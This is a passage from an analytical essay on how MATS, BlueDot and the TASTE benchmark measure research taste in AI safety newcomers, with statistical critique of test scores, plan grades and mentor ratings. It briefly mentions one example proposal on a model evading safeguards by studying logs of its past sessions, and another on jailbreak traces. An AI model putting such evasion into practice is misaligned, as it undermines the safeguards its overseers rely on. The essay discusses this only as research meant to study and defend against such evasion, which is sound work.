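The test may have had nothing to do with that gap. The people who took it already had higher application scores, averaging 2.68 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.25 for those who didn't. They may also have applied to more streams, which would have made them more likely both to encounter a stream that used the test and to be selected by at least one stream.

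### How well the scores matched the rankings

| Tier | Applicants | Average score | Share ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for AI misuse | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

Excluding the flagged applicants, streams were about four times as likely to rank an applicant from the top tier as one from the bottom tier. But they ranked fewer than half of the top-tier applicants, and they ranked six of the 50 who fell below expectations.

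MATS reports that the final score had an AUC of 0.634 (95% confidence interval 0.570 to 0.694), which means it put about 63 out of 100 pairs in the right order. The test does better than guessing, but not by much. Ranked applicants averaged 54.2 points and unranked ones 50.4. The middle half of the unranked group scored between 44.7 and 55.2, so a typical ranked applicant would not have stood out among them.

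On the same 393 people, the general application score had an AUC of 0.624, and the analysts conclude that the test predicts rankings about as well as the application score does. That is true of these people, but the comparison favors the test, because MATS had already used the application score to decide who got this far. The application score's AUC was 0.823 across all 1,683 empirical applicants, 0.678 among the 791 who could apply to streams, and 0.624 among those who took the test. Most of this drop is due to range restriction, since removing the weak applications narrowed the range of scores. However, the 0.823 overstates how well the score predicts rankings, because a stream could hardly rank someone whom MATS had already rejected. Range restriction did not lower the taste test's AUC in the same way, because nobody had filtered applicants on that test.

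The analysts also warn that the test's AUC is too high because stronger applicants took it. I expect that would be wrong for most tests, since selection usually weakens a prediction. Here, the test score was also almost unrelated to the application score, so selecting people by application score should have had little effect on their test scores.

The two parts of the test had a rank correlation of 0.64, meaning that people who did well on one part usually did well on the other. That says something about reliability. If the parts are comparable, the formula for adding raters also works for adding parts, and it puts the reliability of the whole test at

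2 × 0.64 / (1 + 0.64) = 0.78

which is respectable for a short written exercise. It may be too high, though. Both parts seem to use the same scenario, so someone who misread the premise would lose marks twice, and a fluent writer would gain twice.

MATS is considering cutting the test to one part, which would save applicants time, since Part 1 alone predicted rankings as well as the full test did. A second part built on a different scenario would be more useful than either the shorter test or the current one, because it would show whether people who do well on the nanobot scenario also do well on another.

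### What the test adds to the application score

The rank correlation between applicants' test scores and their application scores was 0.03, so the application score was almost useless for predicting the test score.

This is slightly strange, because half of the application score is for research skills, and people with more research experience should have at least somewhat better taste. Perhaps the applicants were already too similar for a relation to be visible. Perhaps the language models that graded the applications rewarded things unrelated to taste, such as a publication that was mostly a supervisor's work. Or the test may measure something else, such as careful reasoning about an unfamiliar text. It can't be measuring pure noise, because scores on its two parts are correlated.

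Whatever the reason, two weak predictors are more useful together if they are unrelated. Suppose each has an AUC of 0.63, and that scores among ranked and unranked applicants follow normal curves with equal spread. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the gap between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.63 corresponds to a gap of 0.47. For unrelated predictors, the gaps combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle:

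√(0.47² + 0.47²) = 0.66

Putting 0.66 back into the first formula gives Φ(0.47), or 0.68.

*Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that, in the real data, adding the test's final score to the application score raised the AUC from 0.624 to 0.669, and adding only Part 1 raised it from 0.625 to 0.676. The combination did nearly as well as the arithmetic predicts. Adding the final score puts about 67 pairs out of 100 in the right order instead of 62.

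The confidence interval for the gain from the final score runs from −0.005 to 0.095, so the true gain could be zero or twice the estimate. Agreement with the worked example doesn't narrow this range, since both calculations depend on the same applicants. The research-taste test added more than anything else MATS tried. The coding test added 0.011, and a score for how applicants prioritised AI risks added 0.028. However, the largest of several noisy estimates is usually a little too high.

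*Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counts how many of five measures, including the taste test, each applicant scored above the median on. Streams ranked 67% of the people who were above the median on all five and 9% of those who were above it on none. Taking the test may explain part of this difference, because people who never took it were counted as not above its median. All 24 people with a perfect count had therefore taken the test, and streams ranked test-takers more often than other applicants. The count predicted ranking about as well as the application score did, with an AUC of 0.680 compared with 0.678.

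### Whether mentors saw the scores

If mentors saw the scores before ranking people, the result is partly circular. Even random scores would have an AUC above 0.5 if mentors used them to break ties, because applicants with higher scores would be ranked more often.

Mentors probably saw the taste scores, though none of the analyses states this outright. Streams opted in to the test, and they would have had little reason to do so without seeing the results. The commentary also explains the flagged applicants' low success by saying that "streams looked past the score when there was evidence of AI misuse", which implies that they had seen it. MATS certainly gave streams other material. According to *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, they saw a language model's advice about which applicants to consider.

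How much this inflates the AUC depends on how heavily mentors relied on the score, and they had plenty of other information about applicants. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes one applicant's impression that an essay was the main reason they were invited to interview.

MATS may be able to settle this with data it already has, because people can apply to several streams and only some streams used the test. If an applicant's score also predicts the decisions of streams that never received it, then the test measures something similar to what mentors independently look for. If the AUC for those streams drops to 0.5, the result was circular.

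### What mentors were choosing

Even with the scores hidden, a mentor's ranking would be an awkward criterion for taste, because mentors also want other things. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability mentor, tells applicants on the *Summer 2026* page that "executing fast on projects is highly important". He also values a good sense of the next steps, but finds it easier to steer a project himself than to teach someone to work quickly. A mentor in his position could sensibly choose a fast programmer with average taste over a slow one with excellent taste. Priorities also vary by stream. MATS estimates that interpretability streams gave a lot of weight to mathematics, while AI control streams cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

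*My MATS 11.0 application experience* shows how much the choice of stream matters. The applicant applied to nine streams, was rejected by eight and joined the ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team. The applicant's taste was presumably the same throughout, so even a perfect test of taste could not have predicted all nine decisions. The low AUC is therefore partly due to the criterion.

A test can also predict whom mentors choose without predicting who does well. MATS's coding test predicted admission in three cohorts but not mentors' later ratings, and the application score may have the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI ran a joint stream with its own five-hour research-engineering exercise. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a rank correlation of 0.05 between the application score and the exercise score for the 87 people who completed the exercise. This is weak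 evidence, because all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection and the confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.26, but it is a good reason not to treat being ranked as proof of ability.

The AUC of 0.634 could understate how well the test measures taste, because mentors also selected for speed and mathematics, or overstate it, because they saw the scores. Comparing the fellows' taste scores with how they later chose and changed their projects would give better evidence. The site has no such data for this cohort because it dates from 10 May 2026, before the fellowship began in June. The fellowship ended in August, so MATS could now make the comparison.

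### Applicants who used AI

The 24 people flagged for misusing AI averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4. The simplest explanation is that a language model could already write a top answer. Graders may also have been more suspicious of polished answers. If so, they missed clumsier AI-written ones, and the flagged group's average is too high. Even then, some of the AI-assisted answers were as good as the best human ones.

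Streams ranked three of the flagged applicants, the same share as in the bottom tier, although the commentary says they "didn't get ranked". The flag worked reasonably well, but anyone using the score alone would have put these applicants at the top. Including them also makes the test look worse at predicting rankings than it was for everyone else. Judging by the tier counts, leaving them out would raise the AUC by about 0.03, to roughly 0.66.

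The bigger problem is that people who used AI without being caught are still counted in the ordinary tiers. MATS bans the use of language models in applications unless a form or test explicitly allows it, and it monitors for them. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that an AI-text detector marked at least one written answer as AI-generated for 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%. The flagged share on the taste test was only 6%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the people who took the test had already been through selection, and the detector makes mistakes, particularly with people who write in a second language and use AI to tidy up their English. Still, the 6% looks like a minimum.

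Suspicion of AI use also causes scoring errors. In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, a study of hiring, about 60% of applicants relied on AI-generated text in their essays. Human screeners tended to mark these applications down, although AI use was not part of the formal criteria. A mentor has good reason to care whether an applicant broke the rules, but lowering a taste score for that reason mixes a judgment of honesty into a measure of taste.

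A top score by a language model is harder to interpret. Models may have some research taste, which is easier to check on real proposals. Or the scoring may reward things they produce easily, such as a long, tidy list of hypotheses with a suitable caveat after each. An easy check would be to have a model write twenty answers, mix them with human ones, and ask experienced researchers which follow-ups they would fund. If the researchers found the model's priorities poor while the rubric gave them full marks, the rubric would need fixing.

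To measure what applicants can do by themselves, MATS could supervise the test or ask them to defend their answers afterwards. Some mentors already do something similar. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a 25-minute interview, aimed mainly at taste, in which the applicant presented a paper received the day before and then discussed research interests. An applicant could prepare the presentation with AI, but would have a harder time with the questions.

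The alternative is to let everyone use AI, which is closer to how researchers work now. The coding test for the autumn cohort did this, with a built-in AI assistant and tasks about evaluating a model's output. A taste test that allowed AI would need a harder scenario, because if the assistant can reach the top tier by itself, an applicant with excellent judgment can't show it.

### Giving the test before and after a course

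MATS uses the test for selection and has since moved it earlier in the process. For the winter 2027 cohort, empirical applicants must complete one or two standardised assessments, covering research taste and technical skills, before they can apply to streams. If low scorers drop out at that point, the taste score will probably predict rankings less well among those who remain, as happened with the application score in the summer, even if the test is no worse.

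To find out whether a course improves taste, its organizers would give the test to the same people at the start and end. Mentors' preferences would no longer matter, since the organizers would compare each participant's results with their own earlier ones. Participants would be less tempted to cheat because admission wouldn't depend on the result, but some might also put in less effort, especially on the last day.

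The course would need a second scenario, because people remember the first one and talk about it. The second might be easier, so half of the participants should start with the first scenario and half with the second. Graders shouldn't know which answers came first.

The admission score would also be a bad baseline for measuring improvement, because people who get in partly on a high score were, on average, a bit lucky that day. The top tier scored about 13 points above the overall average. With a reliability of 0.78, about 22% of that lead is luck, so the same people would score around 3 points lower on a second test even if their taste hadn't changed. Participants could improve slightly during a course and still score lower at the end. Testing them again on the first morning would avoid this.

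The test is much better suited to measuring a group's progress than one person's. The tier averages imply a standard deviation of about 9 points, so with a reliability of 0.78 the typical error in one score is

9 × √(1 − 0.78) = 4.2 points

and the typical error in the difference between two scores is √2 times as large, or about 6 points. If Mira goes from 50 to 56, she may not have improved at all. For a cohort of 26, the size of ARENA's, the error in the average gain shrinks to about 1.2 points, so an average gain of 3 or 4 points would be hard to put down to chance. These errors are probably somewhat too small, because the reliability comes from two parts taken in one sitting, and a new scenario would add noise of its own.

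A gain could still come from practice. People who have done one exercise like this know to list several hypotheses and say how confident they are, and a course could teach that habit in an afternoon. It would help to have a comparison group of applicants who just missed a place and take both tests for a small payment. If they also gain 3 points, the test has detected no benefit from the course. If course participants gain more, they might only have learned what graders like to see, so the second test should include a task they didn't practise in the course, such as choosing between two real proposals.

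The length of the course also affects how to interpret a change in scores. *My Research Process*, a guide to learning research skills, advises readers to expect taste to take a while to develop because feedback on research ideas is so slow. A six-day course may therefore teach its material well without raising scores, and a very large gain more likely means that people learned how to take the test.

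## Graded research plans and mentor ratings

At MATS, reviewers score a research plan that fellows write partway through the programme, and mentors, who meet the fellows every week, rate them. Both measures should contain more information about research judgment than a short test on a fictional scenario. In three cohorts, however, fellows with good plans were only slightly more likely than chance to get good ratings. If both measures captured judgment, these fellows would usually get good ratings too.

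### What a research plan contains

MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) is the assignment sheet for the summer 2024 cohort. Fellows write a plan of two to five pages, which MATS estimates will take five to eight hours. They describe a threat model (a way in which advanced AI could cause serious harm) and a theory of change, list their planned experiments and outputs, and outline what they would do after the programme. They also explain why they chose the project and how it might fail. MATS modelled the plan on a good application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, partly so that fellows would learn to explain their research persuasively.

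Graders gave up to 20 points for the threat model, 40 for the theory of change and 40 for the planned activities. Some of these points were for judgment. For example, graders checked whether the fellow had named the main assumptions and said how the timeline would change if the work failed, which is part of knowing when to stop.

But many of the points are for explaining something, whether or not the explanation is right. A fluent writer could earn points for explaining why a problem is neglected even if twenty people are working on it. Graders did have to decide whether the route to impact seemed reasonable and whether there was enough time, but the rubric doesn't mention controls or comparison groups. So the fellow studying whether monitoring makes a model lie less could score well without noticing the problem with her longer instructions.

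The score may also reflect the judgment of people other than the fellow. Fellows chose their projects in consultation with their mentors and could submit one plan as a team. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that mentors most often "shaped" their scholars' research, while some assigned topics or offered a list. Staff ran a workshop on writing the plan. One mentor was grateful that a research manager (a staff member who checks in with scholars) knew what structure MATS expected in reports and helped a scholar write them. If Mira submits an excellent plan for a question her mentor gave her, her score partly reflects her mentor's judgment and perhaps her research manager's.

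Ten MATS alumni graded the winter 2023–24 plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. Rocket and colleagues take this to show that most scholars can formulate and present a research plan effectively. Whether the score supports this conclusion depends on what the graders thought 76 meant. Mixing in a few old proposals that funders had accepted or rejected, without telling the graders, would have given the score a reference point.

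The scale changed in cohort 9, when MATS introduced a new rubric and renamed the assignment the Final Research Plan. The average score was 78.3 in cohort 7, 79.8 in cohort 8 and 2.8 in cohort 9. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* points out that raw scores aren't comparable across these rubrics, so they can be used to rank fellows within a cohort but not to tell whether plans got better or worse.

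### Plan scores, mentor ratings and publications

MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares those rankings with each fellow's average mentor rating and with publications after the programme. SRP and FRP are the old and new names of the plan. All the correlations are rank correlations.

| Cohort | Fellows with mentor ratings | Plan score and mentor rating | Fellows in publication comparison | Plan score and having published | Plan score and number of publications |
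|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 72 | 0.23 | 76 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 98 | 0.11 | 100 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 9 | 86 | 0.06 | 87 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In the table, the correlation with mentor ratings falls from one cohort to the next and is lowest for the most ambitious rubric, as MATS notes, but the estimates are too imprecise to show a real decline. The 95% confidence interval is about 0 to 0.44 for cohort 7 and about −0.16 to 0.27 for cohort 9. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about 0.13, with an interval from roughly 0 to 0.25, so there is probably some relation, but it is weak. For two fellows in the same cohort, a correlation of 0.13 means that the one with the better plan also has the better mentor rating about 54% of the time.

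The six correlations with publications are effectively zero. The largest is 0.08 and two are negative, so MATS's description of them as "modest but generally positive" is too favorable. Cohort 9 provides little evidence here, because only 14% of its fellows had published anything when MATS did the analysis in May 2026.

### Noise, selection or two different qualities

One possible explanation is noise. Expert reviewers disagree a lot even about finished research. *Just Ask the Model*, which compares a language model's reviews of 60 working papers in economics and social science with those of human experts, describes substantial disagreement among experts using the same rubric. A short research plan is presumably no easier to grade. Mentor ratings are also noisy, since most mentors rate only their own fellows and one mentor's 7 may be another's 9. Team plans add more noise, because two fellows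 who submit one plan get the same score even if their mentor thinks one of them did most of the thinking.

Noise would have to be severe to fully explain the low correlation, though. Under Spearman's formula, a true correlation of 0.6 would fall to 0.13 if both measures had a reliability of about 0.22.

Range restriction makes that less necessary. All of these fellows had passed a competitive selection, and the middle half of cohort 9 had mentor ratings between 6.75 and 8.25. Suppose selection reduced a true correlation of 0.6 to 0.4, about as large a drop as in Zimmermann and colleagues' hypothetical medical school, and each measure had a reliability of 0.5 among the fellows who remained. The observed correlation would be 0.2, which is within the pooled interval. So ordinary amounts of noise and selection could hide a fairly strong relation.

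The two measures may also capture different qualities. A fellow may run fast, careful experiments but have only a vague idea of how they would make AI safer. Her mentor would rate her highly, while the graders would take points off for her theory of change. MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* raises the possibility that the new rubric measures the programme's impact instead of the researcher's quality.

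MATS could partly settle the question by having new graders mark 30 old plans without seeing the original scores. At half an hour each, that is about two days' work. If the two sets of scores agreed closely, noise in the grading could not be the main problem. If they didn't, there would be little point in debating what the plan scores measure.

The low correlations are more surprising because fellows were told in the 2024 assignment to assume that their mentor would read the plan and take it into account when evaluating them. If later cohorts kept this arrangement, a good plan should have raised the mentor's rating directly, which would inflate the correlation.

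MATS concludes that mentor ratings are a cleaner sign than the research plan of whether a fellow did well, but that the plan is still worth keeping because it makes fellows think. That is a sensible reason to keep the plan, but the conclusion about mentor ratings doesn't follow from these correlations, since a low correlation between two measures doesn't show which one is inaccurate. Mentors' views also did poorly in the study by Feldon and colleagues.

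### What mentor ratings measure

In winter 2023–24, MATS asked mentors to rate their scholars' research taste halfway through the programme. Scholars rated their own taste on a scale with unusually clear descriptions. At 5, a scholar can tell when they are stuck but can't necessarily find a direction that will work. At 8, they can typically identify and pursue fruitful directions independently, and at 10 they could lead a research team. Mentors' average ratings were 7.2 for taste, 7.4 for technical depth, 6.9 for breadth and 7.0 for theory of change. Mentors tended to rate scholars higher than the scholars rated themselves.

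MATS's analysis of cohorts 6 to 9 uses four other dimensions: domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. None is called taste. A mentor who thinks a fellow writes excellent code for pointless experiments would probably have to record both opinions under research execution, where they may cancel out.

The four ratings are also correlated. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the ratings that captures the most variation between fellows. This average would capture about 25% of the variation if the four ratings were unrelated and all of it if they were identical. It captured 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% in cohorts 6 to 9, which had 76 to 106 fellows each. All four ratings had similar weights, so this average is close to a plain overall score.

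MATS interprets the pattern as a halo effect. Suppose Tom impresses his mentor in the first week by fixing a bug that had held up the project for a month. The mentor comes to think of Tom as a strong fellow and later gives him an 8 for everything, including AI safety knowledge, which they have hardly discussed. If mentors rate like this, adding a taste rating to the form would mostly repeat their overall impression.

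But mentors who judged each quality separately and without error could produce the same pattern, because the qualities themselves may be correlated. Someone who has read more about AI safety knows which experiments others have already tried, and someone who cares about the mission may work harder. People who are good at one intellectual task also tend to be good at others. The 60–69% figure could reflect these correlations, a halo effect, or both.

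The remaining variation also suggests that mentors distinguish at least two things. MATS warns against reading much into the second component and puts its share at around 10–15%, but its table shows 21–23% in every cohort, and such a steady figure is unlikely to be noise. Cohort 9's shares are almost exactly what two pairs of ratings would produce, with correlations of about 0.8 within each pair and 0.5 between them. Plausibly, one pair is domain skill and research execution, and the other is AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. If so, mentors can at least sometimes tell research skill from commitment, but this would not show whether they can tell good taste from good execution.

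Ratings from a second person would help separate halo from overlap. Suppose one mentor's ratings for execution and knowledge correlate at 0.5. If one mentor's execution ratings predict a different mentor's knowledge ratings nearly as well, the two skills probably overlap. If the correlation between mentors is close to zero, even though they agree about execution, halo is a better explanation. MATS averaged the ratings when more than one mentor evaluated a fellow, so it may already have enough data for a rough check.

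### Predicting mentor ratings from applications

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests whether application data predicts mentors' later ratings of fellows. For cohort 7, the analysts used a coding test, education and counts of skills at three levels. For cohorts 8 and 9, they added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

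These features explained 8% of the variance in mentor ratings in cohort 7, 34% in cohort 8 and 26% in cohort 9. MATS summarises this as less than 25%, which doesn't match its own figures. However, the figures are themselves too high, because a model with several predictors and few people will always fit some noise. If k predictors are pure noise, they explain on average

k / (n − 1)

of the variance among n people. Counting the skill levels separately, there were five predictors for 57 people in cohort 7, so random numbers would have explained about 9%, slightly more than the real features did. With nine predictors, random numbers would have explained about 14% in cohort 8 (67 people) and 17% in cohort 9 (55 people). The standard adjustment for this leaves about 24% and 12%.

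The reviewers' scores therefore seem to have added something. MATS thinks research independence looked meaningful in both later cohorts, and of all the features it is probably the closest to judgment. Still, most of the variation in the ratings remains unexplained. MATS points to what happens after admission, such as the project and how well the fellow and mentor suit each other. Fellows may also have improved at different rates, or the ratings may be noisy. Only the first two explanations would mean that the ratings contain information about fellows that applications lack.

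### Looking back at 60 newcomers

The strongest argument for relying on expert impressions would be that experienced researchers can recognise talent when they meet it. In Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), an anonymous senior researcher describes trying to check this. The researcher listed people they had met before 2021, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, then rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking up what that person had done since. Sixty of these people had been junior and already motivated by AI safety.

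The researcher's ratings changed by an average of only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so the initial ratings had been neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, and the two people who now looked best had seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average" when the researcher first met them. The people who had seemed most promising mostly stayed that way or slipped slightly, while those with low initial ratings changed more and tended to rise.

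A standard deviation of 1.37 sounds small until one learns that most of the ratings were between 5 and 8. If the old and new ratings are equally spread out, with standard deviation s and correlation r, then

standard deviation of the change = s × √(2 × (1 − r))

If the spread s is 1, which is plausible for ratings mostly between 5 and 8, then r is 0.06 and first impressions are nearly useless. If s is 1.5, r is 0.58 and they are quite good. The researcher doesn't give the spread, so we can't judge first impressions from the 1.37 alone. The two missed stars are more informative, though two people is a small sample.

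The researcher also reconstructed the first ratings from memory, years later, and didn't take them too seriously. People who know how things turned out tend to remember having expected it, so the real first impressions may have been less accurate than the remembered ones. But some of the 60 probably did have poor judgment at the time and improved, so a changed rating doesn't always mean the first one was wrong. Chan thinks taste is especially hard to assess in newcomers because almost everyone starts with badly thought-out ideas and gets better with practice.

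A MATS mentor can draw on weeks of regular meetings, which should be much better than one conversation. But Beth Barnes, who was running the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, told Chan that she was often very uncertain about people even after extended work trials. How well they did seemed to depend heavily on things like whether they worked from the office and how much attention she had put into managing them. A mentor's rating may therefore partly reflect how the mentor managed the person.

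### BlueDot's project marks

Introductory courses can grade projects too. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) describes a BlueDot course in which participants had about 20 hours for a project. Half of them submitted one, up from 36% in the March course, and judges rated 56% of the submissions as high quality, up from 42%. That means 28% of all participants submitted a project rated high quality, compared with 15% in March.

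Jones, a course organiser, defines research taste as the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones, and says that BlueDot judged it mainly through these projects. He concluded that participants had improved, but for most this meant going from "poor" to "okay".

The rise from 42% to 56% is harder to interpret. BlueDot had introduced templates for the proposal and the write-up, shown participants examples of top projects, and publicised the marking criteria earlier. Jones thinks the proposal template helped taste quite a lot. It may have, but a template can also improve a project without improving the participant's judgment. If a form has a box for the comparison group, most people will include one, and they may forget it again on their next project. Earlier courses had also relied on staff, facilitators and contacts to mark projects, while for the June course BlueDot hired judges through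 a job advert and screened them with a trial marking task. That was a good change, but the new judges may have been more lenient. BlueDot could have checked this by having them re-mark a dozen projects from March.

BlueDot Impact now runs projects as a separate course, the *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*. Participants spend 25 hours on a project, meet weekly with about eight peers and an expert, and publish a write-up. On the course page, BlueDot promises to feature the best projects but doesn't mention marks, and a demo day showcases the "top projects". Someone must therefore be comparing the projects, and publishing the criteria and scores would make the sprint more useful as evidence.

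Even then, the marks would be weak evidence of how well participants choose questions. Past participants have reproduced findings from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and fixed problems in a software library for interpretability. These are excellent first projects because someone else has already decided what is worth doing.

### Getting more out of the marks

The easiest improvement would be blind scoring, in which graders see neither the fellow's name nor the mentor's, since the same plan may look better when it is linked to a famous researcher. In a small field, graders will sometimes guess whose plan it is, but they can record when they think they have.

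Each plan also needs several graders who score it before they discuss it. For a cohort of 100, four graders spending half an hour on each plan would need 200 hours, which is substantial but far less than the time 100 fellows spend working full time for three months. A language model could be a cheap extra grader. In *Just Ask the Model*, GPT-5 Pro's ratings of overall quality agreed with human experts' ratings at least as well as the experts' ratings agreed with each other, though agreement among the experts was low. A model may also give higher scores to plans that another model helped to write.

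Mentor ratings are harder to repeat because few people know a fellow's work well. But according to MATS, research managers meet weekly with most fellows and mentors. They could fill in the same form without seeing the mentor's answers.

The choice of question needs a separate mark from the execution of the project, preferably given by a different grader. One grader would see only the question, the reasons for it and the alternatives the fellow rejected. Another would take the question as given and mark the methods and results, so that clean code couldn't raise the mark for a dull question. To reduce the mentor's influence, fellows could write a page in their first week ranking three possible projects, before anyone steers them. The final plan should state who proposed the question.

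Mentors could describe particular events as well as giving numbers. They could say whether the fellow dropped a line of work during the programme, what prompted the decision, and whether the mentor or the fellow suggested it first. A mentor with only a general impression of a fellow can easily give an 8 for judgment, but would have trouble answering those questions.

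## Comparing research proposals and scoring by agreement with experts

Marks for a fellow's own project reflect the mentor's judgment as well as the fellow's, and no two fellows have the same project. An evaluator can avoid both problems by giving every fellow the same proposals and asking which are better. This directly tests how well fellows choose research questions, without anyone having to run an experiment. However, it requires an answer key, which usually has to come from experienced researchers.

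The most careful attempt to build such a key is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which was meant for testing whether AI models could take over some of the work of judging safety research. It contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and records which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher preferred. A course could give the same pairs to people, since the task is to read two short proposals and pick one. Baig, Joren and Benton share the pairs on request with people who work in AI safety.

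### How the test came together

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. It started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had pitched to fellows on Anthropic's research programme, and worked backwards from each one to a question that might have prompted it. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45. For each question, the model wrote 80 new proposals, and several rounds of mostly automated selection cut these to three, partly by favouring proposals that resembled the human ones. That left 135 proposals of about 250 words each.

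One proposal is to test whether a model trying to get around its safeguards attacks more successfully after seeing records of its own earlier sessions, including details such as delays, than after reading only a description of the safeguards. A reader has to decide whether either answer would change what anyone does, and whether the comparison would give a clear answer.

AI-written proposals have the advantage that no participant can recognise a famous author or look up how the project went, but they could be unlike anything a fellow would meet in practice. Baig and colleagues have a little evidence on this. In December 2025 they entered two proposals by an earlier AI system in a real selection meeting without telling the selectors. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The team had picked these two from 40, so this result shows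 only that a model's better proposals can pass for ordinary ones.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, four to each question. Working alone at first, each judge read the question's three proposals and gave each one an overall score from 1 to 5, where 1 was a typical AI idea, 3 was something a MATS fellow might suggest over lunch, and 5 was worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for five questions, or six minutes per proposal. The four judges then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements for about twelve minutes per question, and individually revised their scores.

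People who talk to each other tend to agree afterwards, whether or not either was right. So the team compared each researcher with the two people in the other pair, who had not joined their conversation.

### How often the experts agreed

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
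| All | 53% | 49% |

Before the discussions, experienced researchers who had read the same proposals agreed about 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. This is a serious problem for scoring newcomers against one expert's opinion, and it makes the weak correlations between MATS's plan scores and mentor ratings less surprising.

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise in agreement from 53% for all preferences before discussion to 68% for confident preferences after it. The table suggests that this rise is mostly due to the confidence ratings. Discussion did not improve overall agreement, and it may have helped mainly by showing people which of their opinions deserved confidence. Even that is uncertain, because the 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, so the nine-point rise among confident researchers could be chance. When the team averaged the two partners' scores from before the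 discussion, agreement was 57%, which is some reason to think that the conversation itself added information.

For the final test, the team kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counted as the correct answer. To get enough pairs, the team also matched proposals written for different questions. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team therefore capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

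Other researchers agreed with the answer key 77% of the time. For many pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the team compared scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The 77% may be slightly too low, because one person's 3 can mean the same as another's 4. It may also be too high, because the team checked its filters on the same scores it used to estimate agreement. The figure also depended on which surplus pairs the team dropped, and ranged from 70% to 82% when it dropped them at random.

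The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the key on 60% of pairs, and the worst on 41%. This is useful for a course because a participant who pasted these pairs into a model from the summer of 2026 would have gained little, whereas AI-assisted answers to MATS's taste test scored as well as the top human tier. Newer models may do better.

However, it would be unfair to hold a participant to the 77%, because the researchers behind that figure had discussed the proposals with a colleague, and a participant would normally work alone. A better target would be the agreement between the key and the outside researchers' private scores, which the team could calculate from the data it has.

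### Why the experts disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
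| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text, unfamiliar literature and uncertainty about the question account for 37% of the disagreements. An evaluator could prevent many of these disagreements by providing clearer proposals, a background sheet and more than six minutes of reading time. This would make the test more reliable without changing what it measures.

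The first two causes, which account for 44%, are disagreements about research judgment itself. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model past its safeguards) leave detectable traces, because she thought it was a simple first step that someone ought to take. Her partner thought it only did what the question asked and added no new idea. They understood each other, and neither changed their ranking. Both gave respectable reasons, and a participant who chose either proposal for the same reason would be showing judgment, but an answer key can credit only one choice.

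### What a score can show about a person and a class

Suppose a participant gets a share p of n pairs right. The standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 60% on 92 pairs, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) = 0.051, or about five percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about ten points either way. The experts score only 27 points above guessing. One sitting could therefore distinguish someone who guesses from someone who matches the experts, but not a score of 60% from one of 68%.

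Individual gains are even harder to detect. Participants would remember proposals from the first day, so the organiser would have to use half the pairs before the course and half after. With 46 pairs in each half, the margin of error is 14 points on each score and 20 points on the difference. If Mira goes from 55% to 67%, the organiser can't tell whether she improved. For a class of 26, the margin on the average gain is 20/√26, or about 4 points, so an average gain of 6 points would be reasonably clear.

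These margins are too small because they were calculated as if the 92 pairs were separate judgments. The pairs draw on only 50 proposals, and four of those appear ten times each, in 40 different pairs. If Tom misreads one of those four, he could get all ten of its pairs wrong and lose 11 points. In the extreme case, where a participant gets either all ten of such a proposal's pairs right or all ten wrong, the margin on one person's score grows from 10 points to about 22. The organiser also has to keep any proposal from appearing in both halves, which means discarding pairs whose two proposals fall in different halves.

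Dropping the 40 pairs would make the test cleaner but not obviously better. Baig and colleagues put the researchers' agreement on the other 52 pairs at around 70%, only 20 points above guessing. Adding new pairs would help more, but the test is already long. Someone who spent six minutes on each of 50 proposals would need five hours.

### Learning what the experts like

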